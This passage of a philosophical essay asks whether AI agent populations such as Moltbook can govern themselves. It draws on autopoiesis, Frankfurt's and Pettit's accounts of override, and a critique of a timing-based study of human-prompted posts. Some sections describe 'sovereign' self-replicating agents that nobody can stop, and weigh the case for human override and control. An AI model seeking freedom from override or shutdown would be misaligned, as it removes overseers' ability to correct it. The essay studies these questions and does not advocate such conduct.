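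5. Both agents then strengthened the pairings of word and meaning that had worked and weakened the ones that hadn't.

The agents had no dictionary, and none could see what a word meant to another agent. Over several hundred thousand games, they invented thousands of words, and about a hundred of these became a shared core vocabulary for features such as colour, size and position. This agreement emerged without anyone writing the vocabulary into the agents. Humans did have some influence, because visitors to the project's website could create agents and teach them words.

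If two agents meant different things by a word, the hearer would eventually pick the wrong shape on the board, which made the misunderstanding visible. Moltbook had no such check when *isnad* spread there, so thousands of posts could use the word without anyone finding out whether the agents meant the same thing by it. Steels later published a paper titled "The symbol grounding problem has been solved". *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015), a survey of the field, calls the paper ambitious and impressive, and describes Harnad's problem as badly posed because it starts from symbols that somebody has already designed.

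Talking Heads counts against the claim that autonomy requires a body. The agents needed access to cameras, but they had no bodies of their own and borrowed one for only a few minutes at a time. The experiment also shows that a grounded population may have little self-governance. Steels's team wrote the rules of the game, and the agents could neither decline to play nor talk about anything else.

Language models now control robots too, but people still provide the goals. In February 2025 the company Figure showed two humanoid robots, both controlled by the same model, putting away groceries together. People gave them instructions in ordinary language, such as telling one robot to hand a bag of cookies to the other. The robots could handle objects they had not encountered before, which is an advance on looking at coloured shapes, but people decided what the robots were for, as they did with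 Allen.

An incident in *Butter-Bench*, a test that Andon Labs published later in 2025, shows how easily people can mistake having a body for having something at stake. The company put language models in charge of a robot vacuum cleaner. When the robot's battery ran low and it failed to dock, one model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, produced pages of comic despair. But the battery powered only the robot, and the model, which ran in a data centre, would have kept running as before if the battery had died.

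### What a bacterium does for itself

In the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term autopoiesis, or self-making, for what they saw as the defining feature of life. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes its own parts, which keep the network going and separate it from its surroundings. A cell's chemical reactions build its membrane, and the membrane holds in the chemicals that the reactions need.

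In 2009, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, developed this tradition into a definition of agency with three conditions:

1. Individuality: the system marks itself off from its environment, so an observer doesn't have to decide where it ends.
2. Interactional asymmetry: the system is a source of activity and does more than undergo what its environment does to it.
3. Normativity: the system regulates its activity by norms that come from its own organisation, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

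A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient meets all three conditions. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of their tremors, but the tremors serve none of the person's norms, so they aren't actions. When a mother cat pulls her kitten close, the kitten's need for warmth is met by her action rather than its own.

Asymmetry is harder to define than it looks. Barandiaran and colleagues first consider whether an agent is whatever supplies the energy for a movement, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. They also consider statistical measures of what influences what. These would struggle to distinguish a person diving off a cliff from a person falling off it, since gravity and air govern almost the whole descent in both cases. Their solution, slightly simplified, uses three equations:

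dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

Δp = H(S)

S is the state of the agent and E the state of the environment. In the first two equations, each changes in a way that depends on both, which is true for both the diver and the person who slips. The letter p stands for some of the conditions under which the agent and environment affect each other, and F and G depend on those conditions. In the third equation, the agent changes these conditions for a time, which the diver does and the person who slips does not. The diver's leg muscles replace solid ground with free fall, and physics determines the rest of the motion.

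Normativity depends on what Barandiaran and colleagues call precariousness. In the networks they describe, each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. So there is something the system ought to do to keep existing, whether or not anyone is watching. They exclude systems that only satisfy norms imposed from outside, such as a program that maximises a score somebody else chose.

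This view doesn't require the system to be alive, however. Habits could also form a self-sustaining network, since a habit lasts only as long as someone keeps practising it. An artificial agent might therefore qualify as autonomous.

### Simulated hunger

Could a digital population maintain itself in the required sense? The computer scientist Christopher Langton, who helped found the study of artificial life, thought software could literally be alive. Boden (1998), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, quotes him as saying in 1986 that the ultimate goal was to create life in another medium, ideally a virtual one.

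Langton once asked Harnad to imagine a program that encoded the conditions of the early Earth and the mechanisms of evolution, and ran until it had produced virtual animals, virtual people, and finally a virtual Langton and Harnad having the same conversation. If the virtual world had a counterpart for every property of the real one, Langton asked, how could Harnad deny that the life in it was real?

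Harnad accepted the premise but rejected the conclusion. A perfect simulation of the solar system could predict every planet's position, but it would contain no mass or gravity, only symbols that we can interpret as mass and gravity. In the same way, he argued, virtual organisms are "no more alive than a virtual furnace is hot." In the 1980s, the theoretical biologist Howard Pattee had already distinguished a simulation, which represents a process in symbols, from a realization, which is a material instance of it. By this standard, a simulated metabolism represents metabolism without carrying it out. Harnad did think that a synthetic organism made of unfamiliar materials could really be alive.

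Even the people who made the best-known simulations of autopoiesis thought that a simulation doesn't qualify. In the 1970s Milan Zeleny built a grid world with about twenty rules. Its simulated molecules linked up into a membrane, trapped a catalyst inside, and closed the gap if the membrane broke. Boden reports that neither Zeleny nor Maturana and Varela regarded the result as alive, because the repairs didn't happen in physical space.

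Boden distinguishes three senses of metabolism. In the weakest sense, a thing metabolizes if it needs energy to exist, so any running program metabolizes. In a stronger sense, it must have its own supply of energy and use it to act. Grey Walter's mechanical tortoises, small robots from around 1950, met this standard by stopping what they were doing to recharge their batteries. In the biologist's sense, an organism also uses energy to build and maintain its own body, which no program does and none of these robots did. The computer game *Creatures* simulated its animals' blood chemistry, but Boden points out that it contained no actual glucose.

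The same point applies to language-model agents that "starve". Suppose a program keeps an energy number for each agent, lowers it every hour, and stops calling the model for any agent whose number reaches zero. The agent may write desperate messages as the number falls, but nothing inside it is being depleted. It stops because somebody wrote that rule, and the same person could have let agents flourish at zero instead. By contrast, nobody can rewrite a bacterium's chemistry so that it lives without nutrients. Energy rules like Emergence World's can affect what agents do without making energy something they need.

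Defenders of digital life can fairly reply that the agent's end is real even if its hunger isn't. Although a virtual fire burns nothing, the agent never posts again after the rule takes effect. The resource can be real as well. In the biologist Tom Ray's program Tierra, strings of computer code copied themselves and competed for the computer's limited memory. Some evolved to use other strings' copying instructions because shorter code left room for more copies. Similarly, an agent with a prepaid budget for model calls can run out of money whether or not anyone has written a rule about hunger. Such an agent is closer to Walter's tortoises, though it still doesn't build or repair a body.

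The comparison with a furnace also fails for much of what a society does. Heat is a physical property, so a description of heat isn't hot. But a proof consists of information, so the proof that Anthropic's agents wrote is a real proof. If agents agree on a rule and keep to it, it seems equally odd to say that they only simulated having a rule. Harnad could answer that the rule means nothing to the agents, but that repeats the grounding claim, which an agent's dealings with code and money partly answer. The distinction between simulation and realization is a good reason to doubt that agents hunger or die, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they coordinate.

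### Do language-model agents meet the conditions?

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the three conditions to language models. They think a model fails the individuality and normativity conditions and partly fails the asymmetry condition. They conclude that language models are automata, able to carry out complicated operations without supervision but unable to define their own identity or norms.

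The verdict on asymmetry is the most open to change. A bare model only responds to its prompt, and Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and acts on notes and photographs he leaves himself. Memory files and tools help, they concede, because a system that writes its own later input is no longer driven only by the first prompt. An OpenClaw agent that edits its heartbeat checklist changes the conditions under which the world will later act on it, somewhat as the diver does.

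Part of their evidence on normativity is out of date. They point out that a model never detects its own mistakes unless somebody prompts it to look. Agents now run tests on their own code and fix what fails without being told about the particular error. But this doesn't affect the main objection, that the standard comes from outside the agent. The agent treats a failed test as a failure because of its training and its owner's instructions.

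People also take many of their norms from outside. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for this, provided that the individual adopts the norm and is affected by succeeding or failing to meet it. During training, failure does affect a model, because the training process adjusts it. After that, an agent can fail at a task and remain unchanged except for a line in its notes. A reputation that changed how other agents treated it would be a more lasting effect, but Moltbook's votes seem to have had little influence on what agents wrote.

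Individuality is the hardest condition for a software agent to meet. It isn't obvious whether the individual would be the model (which thousands of agents may share), the folder of files, or the computer. None of these depends on the others the way a cell's parts do. If an agent stops running, its persona file doesn't decay, the model goes on serving other customers, and the computer stays on. An owner could start the agent again after a year and find it unchanged. Boden notes that a frozen spore might also stop all activity and still count as alive, but the spore has to rebuild itself once it thaws. The Bau Lab agents' repairs kept some of their tools working but did not help produce the model or the computer.

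The best candidate for self-maintenance is probably a habit. An agent reads its notes, acts on them, and writes new notes that lead it to do the same next time. If it stopped doing this, the pattern would fade as the notes went out of date. This looks a little like the networks of habits that Barandiaran and colleagues describe, although OpenClaw's default instructions call for the notes. A much better case would be an agent that continued a project because of its own notes after its owner had deleted the instruction to pursue it.

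Autonomy may also not require precariousness at all. A woman who needed no food and couldn't be injured would presumably still choose her friends, change her mind and refuse orders. A defender of the requirement can reply that her habits and commitments would still need upkeep. Barandiaran and Almendros do describe human goals in this way, giving the example of a philosopher who struggles to write well because being a philosopher is part of who she is. But then autonomy depends on the agent working to preserve an identity, rather than on the threat of physical breakdown. The bacterium raises the opposite problem, because it meets all the conditions but can't question any of its goals. The conditions explain how a goal can come from within a system, but self-governance also seems to involve being able to reject a goal.

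### Who keeps the agents running

Every agent population depends on people for chips, electricity and payment. Depending on something outside can't alone rule out autonomy, because Barandiaran and colleagues include such dependence in their definition. Bacteria need sugar, human societies need sunlight and rain, and a city would soon starve if farmers elsewhere stopped sending food.

Scholars disagree about whether a human society maintains itself. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, argues that groups can meet the three conditions even though they aren't living things, but she accepts that their living members make this possible. The management scholar John Mingers objects that a society doesn't produce its members the way a cell produces its parts. People are produced biologically, and they can leave a group or belong to several. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann had tried to avoid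 this difficulty by treating communications, rather than people, as the parts of a society, since each communication gives rise to more.

Luhmann's description fits Moltbook surprisingly well, since the forum consists of little except posts that set off further posts. Mingers's objection also applies there. He argues that communications don't produce one another unaided, and asks how they arise from the individuals who take part. People in a human group feed themselves and look after one another, whereas each new post on Moltbook needs a call to a model that somebody has paid for.

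The comparison with human societies fails here. When food runs short, hunger drives people to plant more, ration what they have or move away. If the money for Moltbook's servers ran out, its agents would stop mid-discussion. People also raise and teach the next generation, while new agents arrive because companies train models and owners install them. As long as people do all this for the agents, the agents are like the kitten, which depends on someone else for what it needs to keep going. We could draw the boundary around the agents and their owners together, as the cognitive scientist Fred Cummins does with the cat and her kittens. The combined system might then meet all three conditions, but it would do so because of the people in it.

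A group can depend on outside resources and still have its own goals. A monastery, for example, may live entirely on donations and choose its own abbot, rule and work. Relying on donors can threaten its self-governance in a way that relying on sunlight cannot, because donors can attach conditions to their money. People who pay for AI agents usually do attach conditions, because they run the agents for a purpose. Even if they attached none, they could still withdraw the money, which is a form of override.

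An agent could narrow the gap by earning money and paying for its own server. It would then buy electricity much as people buy food, and we don't usually consider people less autonomous for buying food. Ma and Narayanan's imaginary agent partly does this by selling code fixes and small programs. But it still needs its human partner to transfer the money and pass the identity checks, and earning the money was the partner's idea.

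## The view that no society is autonomous while people can override it

On the strictest view of override, no agent population is autonomous while people can stop, edit or reset it at will, because the agents do everything by permission, whether or not anyone ever withdraws it. Even an agent that paid for its own server would run only as long as nobody chose to shut it down. Nobody intervened in Smallville during the experiment, but on this view Isabella's party went ahead only because the researchers let it.

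### What people can do to an agent

People may be able to override an agent by pausing it, deleting it, rewriting its memory or goals, or changing its environment. They may also be able to reset it, which discards its recent memories and restarts it from an older copy.

Pausing or deleting an agent can prevent an act but can't produce one. If an operator pauses an agent halfway through a speech against a tax, the speech comes late or never, but the operator hasn't written any of it. Moltbook's operators did something similar to every agent when they took the forum offline for a time. An operator who instead removes an agent's memory of the arguments against the tax may get a speech in favour of it, and is then largely responsible for what the agent says. Changing the environment usually affects agents less directly. If the operator floods a field, the agents have a reason to move, as people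 would, but they still work out where to go.

People can hold any of these powers for years without using them. It is hard to tell from a transcript whether they have used one, because if someone alters an agent's memory file, the agent will report the altered version as what happened. A transcript is even less help in finding out who holds a power, so we have to check who has the passwords.

### Frankfurt's intervener

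The override view seems to draw support from a familiar idea about responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) states that we are morally responsible for an act only if we could have acted differently. If an operator would have reversed any other decision, the agents couldn't have done otherwise, which seems to suggest that the decision wasn't theirs.

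In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) argued that the principle is false. In one of his examples, Jones decides to do something for his own reasons, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts from fear alone, we excuse him. But if he acts only on his earlier decision, Frankfurt thinks he is as responsible as if nobody had threatened him, even though the threat would have been enough to make him act.

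One could object that Jones was still able to defy the threat, so Frankfurt changed the example. Black wants Jones to do a certain thing but prefers to stay hidden. He waits until Jones is about to decide and can tell what the decision will be, perhaps because Jones's face twitches before only one of the choices. If Jones is about to choose something else, Black will use a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of his brain to change the choice. Jones decides by himself to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones had no alternative, but this "played no role at all in leading him to act as he did." Frankfurt adds that a machine programmed to do Black's job would serve just as well, which makes the example similar to an automated monitor watching over agents.

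Philosophers still argue about the case. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* discusses the objection that Jones keeps a small alternative, a "flicker", because he could have given the other sign. Defenders of the example reply that a twitch isn't a decision, so it is too slight to make him responsible. Alvarez, in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the ‘Principle of Alternate Possibilities’*, objects that the example is incoherent. It requires Black to have a way to make Jones perform an action he can't avoid, and she argues that our concept of acting rules this out. If she is right, an operator who edited an agent's memory to force its vote would produce only something that looked like the agent's vote.

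Neither objection helps the override view. Both defend the principle on the grounds that Black could not take away every alternative. If that is true, Jones had more freedom than Frankfurt supposed, and his act was no less his own.

Frankfurt's argument has two other limits that matter more for agents. First, Jones acts for his own reasons, but critics deny that an agent does so if its owner wrote its persona file. The argument can show that an unused override doesn't stop an act from being the agent's own, but it can't show that the act was the agent's own to begin with. Second, Jones doesn't know about Black, whereas agents may well know that somebody can reset them. If an agent drops a proposal because it might annoy the operator, the operator's power has changed the outcome even though nobody used it. Researchers could check for this by running the same population again without the lines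 that mention an operator.

### Pettit's indulgent employer

Other philosophers think unused power matters even if it changes nothing anyone does. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, defends this view and traces it to ancient Rome, where a slave with a kind master was still a slave. In his modern example, an employer can fire a worker for speaking for or against the government but lets her say what she likes at election time. For Pettit, she has latitude but not liberty, because she can speak freely only as long as the employer is willing.

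On Pettit's account, someone interferes with a person's choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (for example by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Someone dominates the choice if they have the power to interfere in it more or less at will. People have freedom as non-domination when they are secure, equally with others, against such power over their basic liberties, which are the choices that matter most for living well in their society. This security needn't be complete, as long as people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Prospect's *Just freedom* quotes Pettit as saying that you can't be free under another's will "even if that other person is really nice to you."

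Most kinds of override fit this definition. Deleting an agent removes all its options, changing the environment can replace some of them, and planting a false memory misrepresents them. Rewriting an agent's goals doesn't clearly fit, because it changes what the agent wants and leaves its options as they were, though it seems, if anything, more intrusive than the others.

A common objection is that the definition makes everybody unfree. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, drawing on earlier work by Thomas Simpson, points out that other people could always band together and interfere with you, however well your laws protect you. Pettit replies that this confuses power someone already has, such as an employer's power to fire you, with power that people would have only if they organized. A crowd that might form has no power over you yet, because its members have no shared plan and can't count on one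 another to join in. Similarly, the owners of Moltbook's agents could end most of the discussion by switching them all off at once, but they have no plan to do so, and as a group they don't dominate the forum. Each owner does have power over their own agent, and the site's operators have power over the whole forum.

Pettit also requires that those who dominate know about their power. When Moltbook's database was open to anyone who found the key, a stranger who hadn't noticed the key did not yet dominate any agent in Pettit's sense. The researchers at Wiz dominated the agents once they found the key, though they used it only to test and report the flaw.

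Pettit agrees with Kolodny that domination matters only when its victims are natural persons, and he assumes that the domination of a group matters because of its effect on the people in it. His definition of domination can still describe who has power over a population of AI agents, but it doesn't follow that anyone has been wronged.

### Two towns

Imagine two simulated towns, Alder and Birch, with 40 agents each. They run on the same model with the same persona files and the same random choices, so the same things happen in both. In Alder, an operator can edit any agent's memory but never does, and the agents don't know about him. In Birch, nobody can edit anything. The agents in each town debate whether to spend their budget on a library or a bridge, and vote 23 to 17 for the library.

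By Frankfurt's reasoning, the vote in Alder belongs to its agents as much as the vote in Birch belongs to Birch's agents. Without the operator, each agent in Alder would have read the same arguments and voted the same way. This is true even if the operator wanted the library and would have altered a few memories had the bridge been ahead. If he had no preference, it is even easier to call the vote theirs, because the agents could have chosen the bridge.

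By Pettit's reasoning, the towns differ from the first day. Alder has a library only because the operator lets it have one, and he could change his mind tomorrow. A private vow never to interfere wouldn't help, because nothing would hold him to it.

I don't think these verdicts conflict. Frankfurt's argument is about whose act the vote was, which depends on what led to it. Pettit's is about the group's standing, meaning whether its decisions hold regardless of what an outsider wants. The override view goes wrong when it infers that a group's acts aren't its own because an outsider could override them. The operator who let Alder build a library didn't choose the library, just as a landlord who lets a tenant paint the kitchen hasn't painted it. But the view is right that Alder lacks the final say in its own affairs, and having that say is often what we mean when we call a region or a country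 autonomous.

The two questions do overlap, because some acts depend on standing. Both towns might promise to keep the library open for ten years. Birch's agents could break the promise, but no outsider could make them forget it. Outsiders control whether Alder's agents will remember the promise next week, and can undo any decision those agents make.

The count also shows what changes when the operator does intervene. Suppose he edited two agents' memories, and both switched from the bridge to the library but persuaded no one else. The library would have won without him by 21 votes to 19, so the result is still the town's, even though those two votes aren't the agents' own. If he edited four agents with the same effect, the bridge would otherwise have won by 21 to 19, so the result is his. An override can therefore make some of a population's acts no longer its own without affecting the rest,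 so a single edit doesn't turn everything the agents do afterward into a performance.

### Children, employees, colonies and citizens

With people, we already separate the question of who did something from the question of who could have stopped it. Parents can cancel nearly anything a ten-year-old starts, but if she builds a den in the garden, we credit her with building it without concluding that she is independent. Her parents' power does have legal limits and shrinks as she grows up, whereas an operator's power over agents normally has no such limits and doesn't shrink over time.

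An employer can cancel a saleswoman's project and in many places can fire her for almost any reason, but her decisions are still her own. Pettit would protect her with employment law rather than rely on her having a good boss. She is also much less exposed to her employer's power than an agent is to its operator's. Her employer can't edit her memory, and she can quit, while an operator can remove both an agent's means of leaving and its wish to leave.

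Colonies are probably the closest comparison, because they make rules under somebody else's power. The American colonial assemblies had passed their own laws for generations, and they were the real authors of the ones the British Parliament left alone. In 1766 Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on the colonies, but it also declared that it could make laws for them in all cases. Ten years later the Declaration of Independence listed that claim among the colonists' grievances, because it left Parliament free to overrule the assemblies whenever it chose.

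Canada is a harder case for the strict view. Until 1982, only the British Parliament could change important parts of the Canadian constitution, but by convention it did so only when Canada asked. Britain had a legal power that it couldn't in practice use as it liked, and it would be strange to say that Canada didn't govern itself in 1975.

Citizens present the opposite case, because states override them constantly. They tax people, fine them and close their businesses, which is far more than Alder's operator ever does. Pettit nevertheless thinks that citizens can be free under the law, provided that the state's power isn't arbitrary. By "arbitrary" he means unchecked, not unfair. He describes three powers that a state must lose:

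1. The power to keep people inside its borders. A constitutional right to leave removes it.
2. The power to single out individuals. General laws and independent courts limit it.
3. The power to impose whatever general laws it likes. Elections, protests and legal challenges limit it.

If these checks work well enough, a person who loses out can regard the loss as tough luck. Pettit's example is someone who learns that the state will build a prison near her home. She may hate the decision, but she has good reason to think the system would have produced it even if no official had anything against her. So a power that officials use every day under strict rules can be less dominating than an unchecked power that nobody ever uses.

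Alder's operator could adopt rules as well. He might promise to pause an agent only if it sends out malicious code, apply that rule to every agent, and let an outside reviewer reverse his decisions. The agents would then depend less on his moods. But if he can drop the rule whenever he likes, it doesn't restrain him, and Moltbook's operators have shown how quickly a platform can rewrite its instructions. Even if he couldn't drop the rule, someone else would still be imposing it on the agents. Citizens, by contrast, share control of the laws they live under, and Pettit thinks their freedom from domination by the state depends on that.

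The strict view is therefore right about societies that people can override at will, but too broad if it covers every override. A population of agents that shared control over the rules for stopping it could count as self-governing in Pettit's sense, even if people could still stop it. Moltbook's agents don't share control over any such rules.

### Agents that are said to own themselves

Some developers have tried to do without the operator. COAI Research's *Position* examines Automaton, a Conway Research project with the tagline "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." Conway Research presents it as the first AI that can earn its own existence, improve itself and replicate without needing a human.

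The people who keep such a system running are easy to overlook. CryptoRank reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thought it inaccurate to call the agent Automaton self-sovereign because it runs on infrastructure from OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe self-sustaining agents as an emerging prospect and find that technical barriers remain.

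Pettit distinguishes between self-sufficiency and independence from another person's will, so an agent that has to buy computing power isn't dominated for that reason alone. But if one company could cut off the agent's model whenever it wanted, the agent would depend on that company's will, however much money the agent had earned.

A bigger problem for the claim of self-ownership is that an agent's goals can come from someone else. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) discusses agents it calls sovereign because nobody, including the people who set them up, can stop them. People use these agents to earn money, and the human principal still "sets the objective, and harvests the surplus." Such an agent would be free from at least one important kind of override while working entirely for someone else. If its owner later regretted the objective but couldn't change it, the agent would keep pursuing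 it. The owner's old wishes would then govern the agent more firmly than they would an ordinary agent, whose owner can still edit its instructions.

Being free from override doesn't make Birch self-governing either, because somebody wrote its agents' persona files. A claim that an agent owns itself may be about who can switch it off, who receives its income or who chose its aims, and the answer can be different for each.

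### The case for keeping people in control

Many people who would accept all this think that agents should never be free from human override. On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He wants an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, with four guardrails (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The first is that AI does what people want and that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in."

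The main argument for this is that nobody can yet guarantee how these systems will behave. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter to Burnham in which the government's AI Security Institute says there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. If so, the power to stop a model is one of the few protections left when its training has gone wrong. The argument gets stronger as agents do more on their own, because a mistake can go further before anyone notices. In a related point about Automaton, Buterin warned against "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs (ForkLog, *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*, 2026). He thinks this already leads agents to produce junk instead of solving people's problems.

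Pope Leo XIV's argument is mainly about responsibility. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, a speech to AI experts on October 30, Leo XIV (2026) said that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under effective human oversight. He also opposed giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, which could leave people who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity," in the English wording quoted in Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*. An agent that nobody owned or could stop would be the clearest case of this problem, because its victims would have no one to sue.

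These arguments are about whether an agent society should be autonomous, not whether one is. Someone could want a switch precisely because they believe a population fully governs itself, while someone who thinks all agents are puppets might not mind removing the switch from a harmless forum. Leo's claim that machines are tools, not persons, is a factual one. If he is right, Alder's operator wrongs nobody by holding his power, but the library was still not the operator's idea. If he is wrong and some agents can be wronged, their interests would have to be weighed against the safety of everyone they might harm, and Pettit's theory provides no method for doing that.

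People who want humans to stay in control can also disagree about which humans should have it and under what rules. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's position with President Trump's, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Both would leave a human in charge, but Burnham wants independent experts to check the developers. Leo, too, asks for independent oversight and a way to challenge decisions about how people develop and use AI. Burnham and Leo want these checks to protect people from those who run AI, but the checks would also make override less arbitrary for the agents.

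The kinds of override also differ in how much safety they provide. Quickly pausing a population does a lot to limit harm, and it doesn't dictate what any agent says. Secretly editing memories usually adds less protection, and afterwards it is hard for anyone, including the operator's own colleagues, to know what the agents would have done otherwise. Pausing isn't always enough, because an agent with a dangerous goal will still have it when it starts again. Somebody then has to change the goal or keep the agent switched off, but they can do so openly and record what they changed.

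## Who wrote the posts: evidence from timing

The owners of Moltbook's agents don't publish what they tell them, so researchers have to infer from the forum how often people steered the posts. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) cites the Network Contagion Research Institute, which examined about 47,000 early posts and found it "fundamentally ambiguous" whether people or AI had written them. Li argues that posting times resolve much of this ambiguity, and that people were behind most of what made the forum famous.

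### Measuring the gaps

Li's method relies on the heartbeat. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts should leave gaps of about four hours, whereas a person can prompt an agent at any moment. To measure how uneven an agent's gaps are, Li uses the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps / mean gap

The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical gap lies from the mean. If an agent's gaps average four hours and typically differ from that by one hour, its coefficient is 0.25. Li takes a coefficient below 0.5 as a sign that the agent is autonomous, one above 1.0 as a sign of human influence, and anything in between as ambiguous.

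The study covers 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents, from the launch to February 10. Only 9,838 agents had written the five posts Li required for a score, so the other 82 percent have none. Li classified 15.3 percent of the scored agents as autonomous, 54.8 percent as human-influenced and 29.9 percent as ambiguous. Li did the study in under three weeks, with a lot of help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

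The timing can't separate impersonation from live prompting, because a person who types a post and a person who tells an agent to write one can leave the same gaps. Some readers overlooked this limit. ETV Bharat's *The Curious Case Of 'AI-Only' Social Platform Moltbook* (2026), for example, said that the study had caught humans "writing in character".

Li's data also apparently lack most of the forum's scripted posts. Li describes the collection as exhaustive, but Feng and colleagues counted 356,389 token orders on February 9 alone, more than all the posts in Li's two-week dataset.

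### Clocks, scripts and choosy agents

We can test the measure on an agent whose history we know because we have made it up. It wakes every four hours, reads the forum, and posts with probability p, depending on whether it finds anything worth saying. Nobody prompts it after the first day. Its mean gap is 4/p hours and the standard deviation is 4√(1 − p)/p hours, so:

coefficient of variation = √(1 − p)

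This is below 0.5 only if p is above 0.75. An agent that posts on three visits out of ten scores 0.84, which Li would call ambiguous, even though no person prompted it. As an agent posts on fewer of its visits, its score approaches 1, which is also the score of an agent that a person prompts at completely random times. Agents that post on nearly every visit therefore look more autonomous on this test than more selective agents.

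A script that posts the same advertisement every four hours would count as autonomous, because its gaps are all equal and it scores about zero, even though it contains no model and chooses nothing. Any computer's scheduler can run such a script with one line of instructions. Li accepts that operators could imitate a heartbeat by scheduling their prompts, but thinks that keeping it up would take sustained effort. The agents that Li classes as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, whereas an agent that posted once per visit on a four-hour heartbeat would post six times a day. Some of Li's agents may have had shorter heartbeats, and some were probably scripts.

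So a low coefficient is good evidence that something is running on a schedule. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), a study of online markets that borrows Li's approach, uses it as evidence of "automation-consistent behavior", which is a better name for what the coefficient detects. It doesn't show whether an account is self-directed, since a schedule only determines when the account posts.

A high coefficient is harder to interpret. Lewis lists several reasons why an automated agent might post at irregular times: another agent mentions it and wakes it up, it hits a rate limit and has to retry, its owner shuts the laptop, or the owner's credit with the model company runs out. Lewis concludes that irregular timing is only some evidence that an account isn't automated, though regular timing can establish that one is.

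Zerhoudi and colleagues show how weak that evidence can be. They took the 100 most active agents still running near the end of their data and measured the gaps between all their actions, including comments. By their cut-off of 0.7, 99 of the 100 were irregular. But the median gap for these agents was under four minutes, and the busiest one made 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is too fast for a person to have been typing them.

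Speed is therefore a more reliable sign of automation than regularity, and Lewis relies on it. On January 30, the agent eudaemon_0 submitted two comments of more than 700 characters each within a thousandth of a second of each other. Moltbook later suspended this agent temporarily because it had failed the forum's test for being an AI. Such speed only rules out someone typing each comment as it appears, since an owner could have ordered both comments with a one-sentence prompt.

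Live prompting also doesn't always mean that the person supplied the content. According to an introductory post by an agent called S1nth, which Lewis quotes, its owner told it to go and post while he scrolled through his phone. If that is true, he caused the post to appear when it did, which its timing might reveal, but he let the agent choose the subject. The advertising script, by contrast, posts on a regular schedule, but its wording is entirely human. We would tend to get both cases wrong if we used Li's measure to decide who was responsible for the content.

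### The shutdown as a natural experiment

Nobody had a list of posts known to be prompted or unprompted, so Li needed an independent check on the measure. The first version of the paper, dated February 7, seemed to provide one. Li found that the most irregular agents wrote posts that looked more promotional than those of the most regular agents, and were more likely to have owners with no followers on X (28.5 percent against 18.3 percent). Li argued that if timing reflected only random variation, it would have no systematic relationship with content or owners.

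In a revised version five days later, with more data and with comments left out of the timing, Li found no significant association between timing and either content (P = 0.20) or ownership (P = 0.42). By the reasoning of the first version, this should count against the timing measure. Li concludes instead that timing, content and ownership capture different dimensions of human involvement. That is possible. The content test had also become cruder, because it matched keywords instead of using a language model's ratings. This could explain why the association with content disappeared, but not why the association with ownership did too.

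The case for the measure now depends mostly on the shutdown. After the security breach, Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, according to Li, and reset every agent's login token before reopening on February 3. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 percent were irregular, compared with 36.9 percent overall. Li infers that agents people were running by hand came back first, while the others had to wait for their owners to notice.

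It's a clever idea, because Moltbook closed for reasons that had nothing to do with how any particular agent worked. The trouble is that the shutdown itself makes an agent look irregular. Li's Methods section describes removing gaps of less than a second, but doesn't mention removing the shutdown. Imagine a perfectly regular agent with nineteen gaps of 4 hours and one of 44:

mean gap = (19 × 4 + 44) / 20 = 6 hours

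standard deviation = √[(19 × 2² + 38²) / 20] ≈ 8.7 hours

coefficient of variation ≈ 8.7 / 6 ≈ 1.45

This agent counts as human-influenced because the forum was closed. A longer record barely helps. Over the full fourteen days, an agent with about 73 four-hour gaps besides the shutdown would still score 1.02.

Every agent that posted before the shutdown and returned within six hours has a gap like this in its record. Many of the agents in the overall figure have no such gap, because they posted only before the shutdown or only after it. So we should expect the early returners to look unusually irregular even if no human prompted them.

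Li also compares the early returners with an outdated overall share. The 36.9 percent matches the first version of the paper, in which Li needed only three posts to classify an agent. The overall share in the second version is 54.8 percent. Using that figure would reduce the difference from 51 percentage points to 33, although the early returners' 87.7 percent might also change if Li recalculated it.

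Elsewhere in the paper, Li describes the same days differently. Between February 3 and 6, 47.9 percent of the active agents that Li could classify were autonomous, up from 9.2 percent just before the shutdown. Li explains the increase by saying that heartbeat agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and so resumed before people re-engaged.

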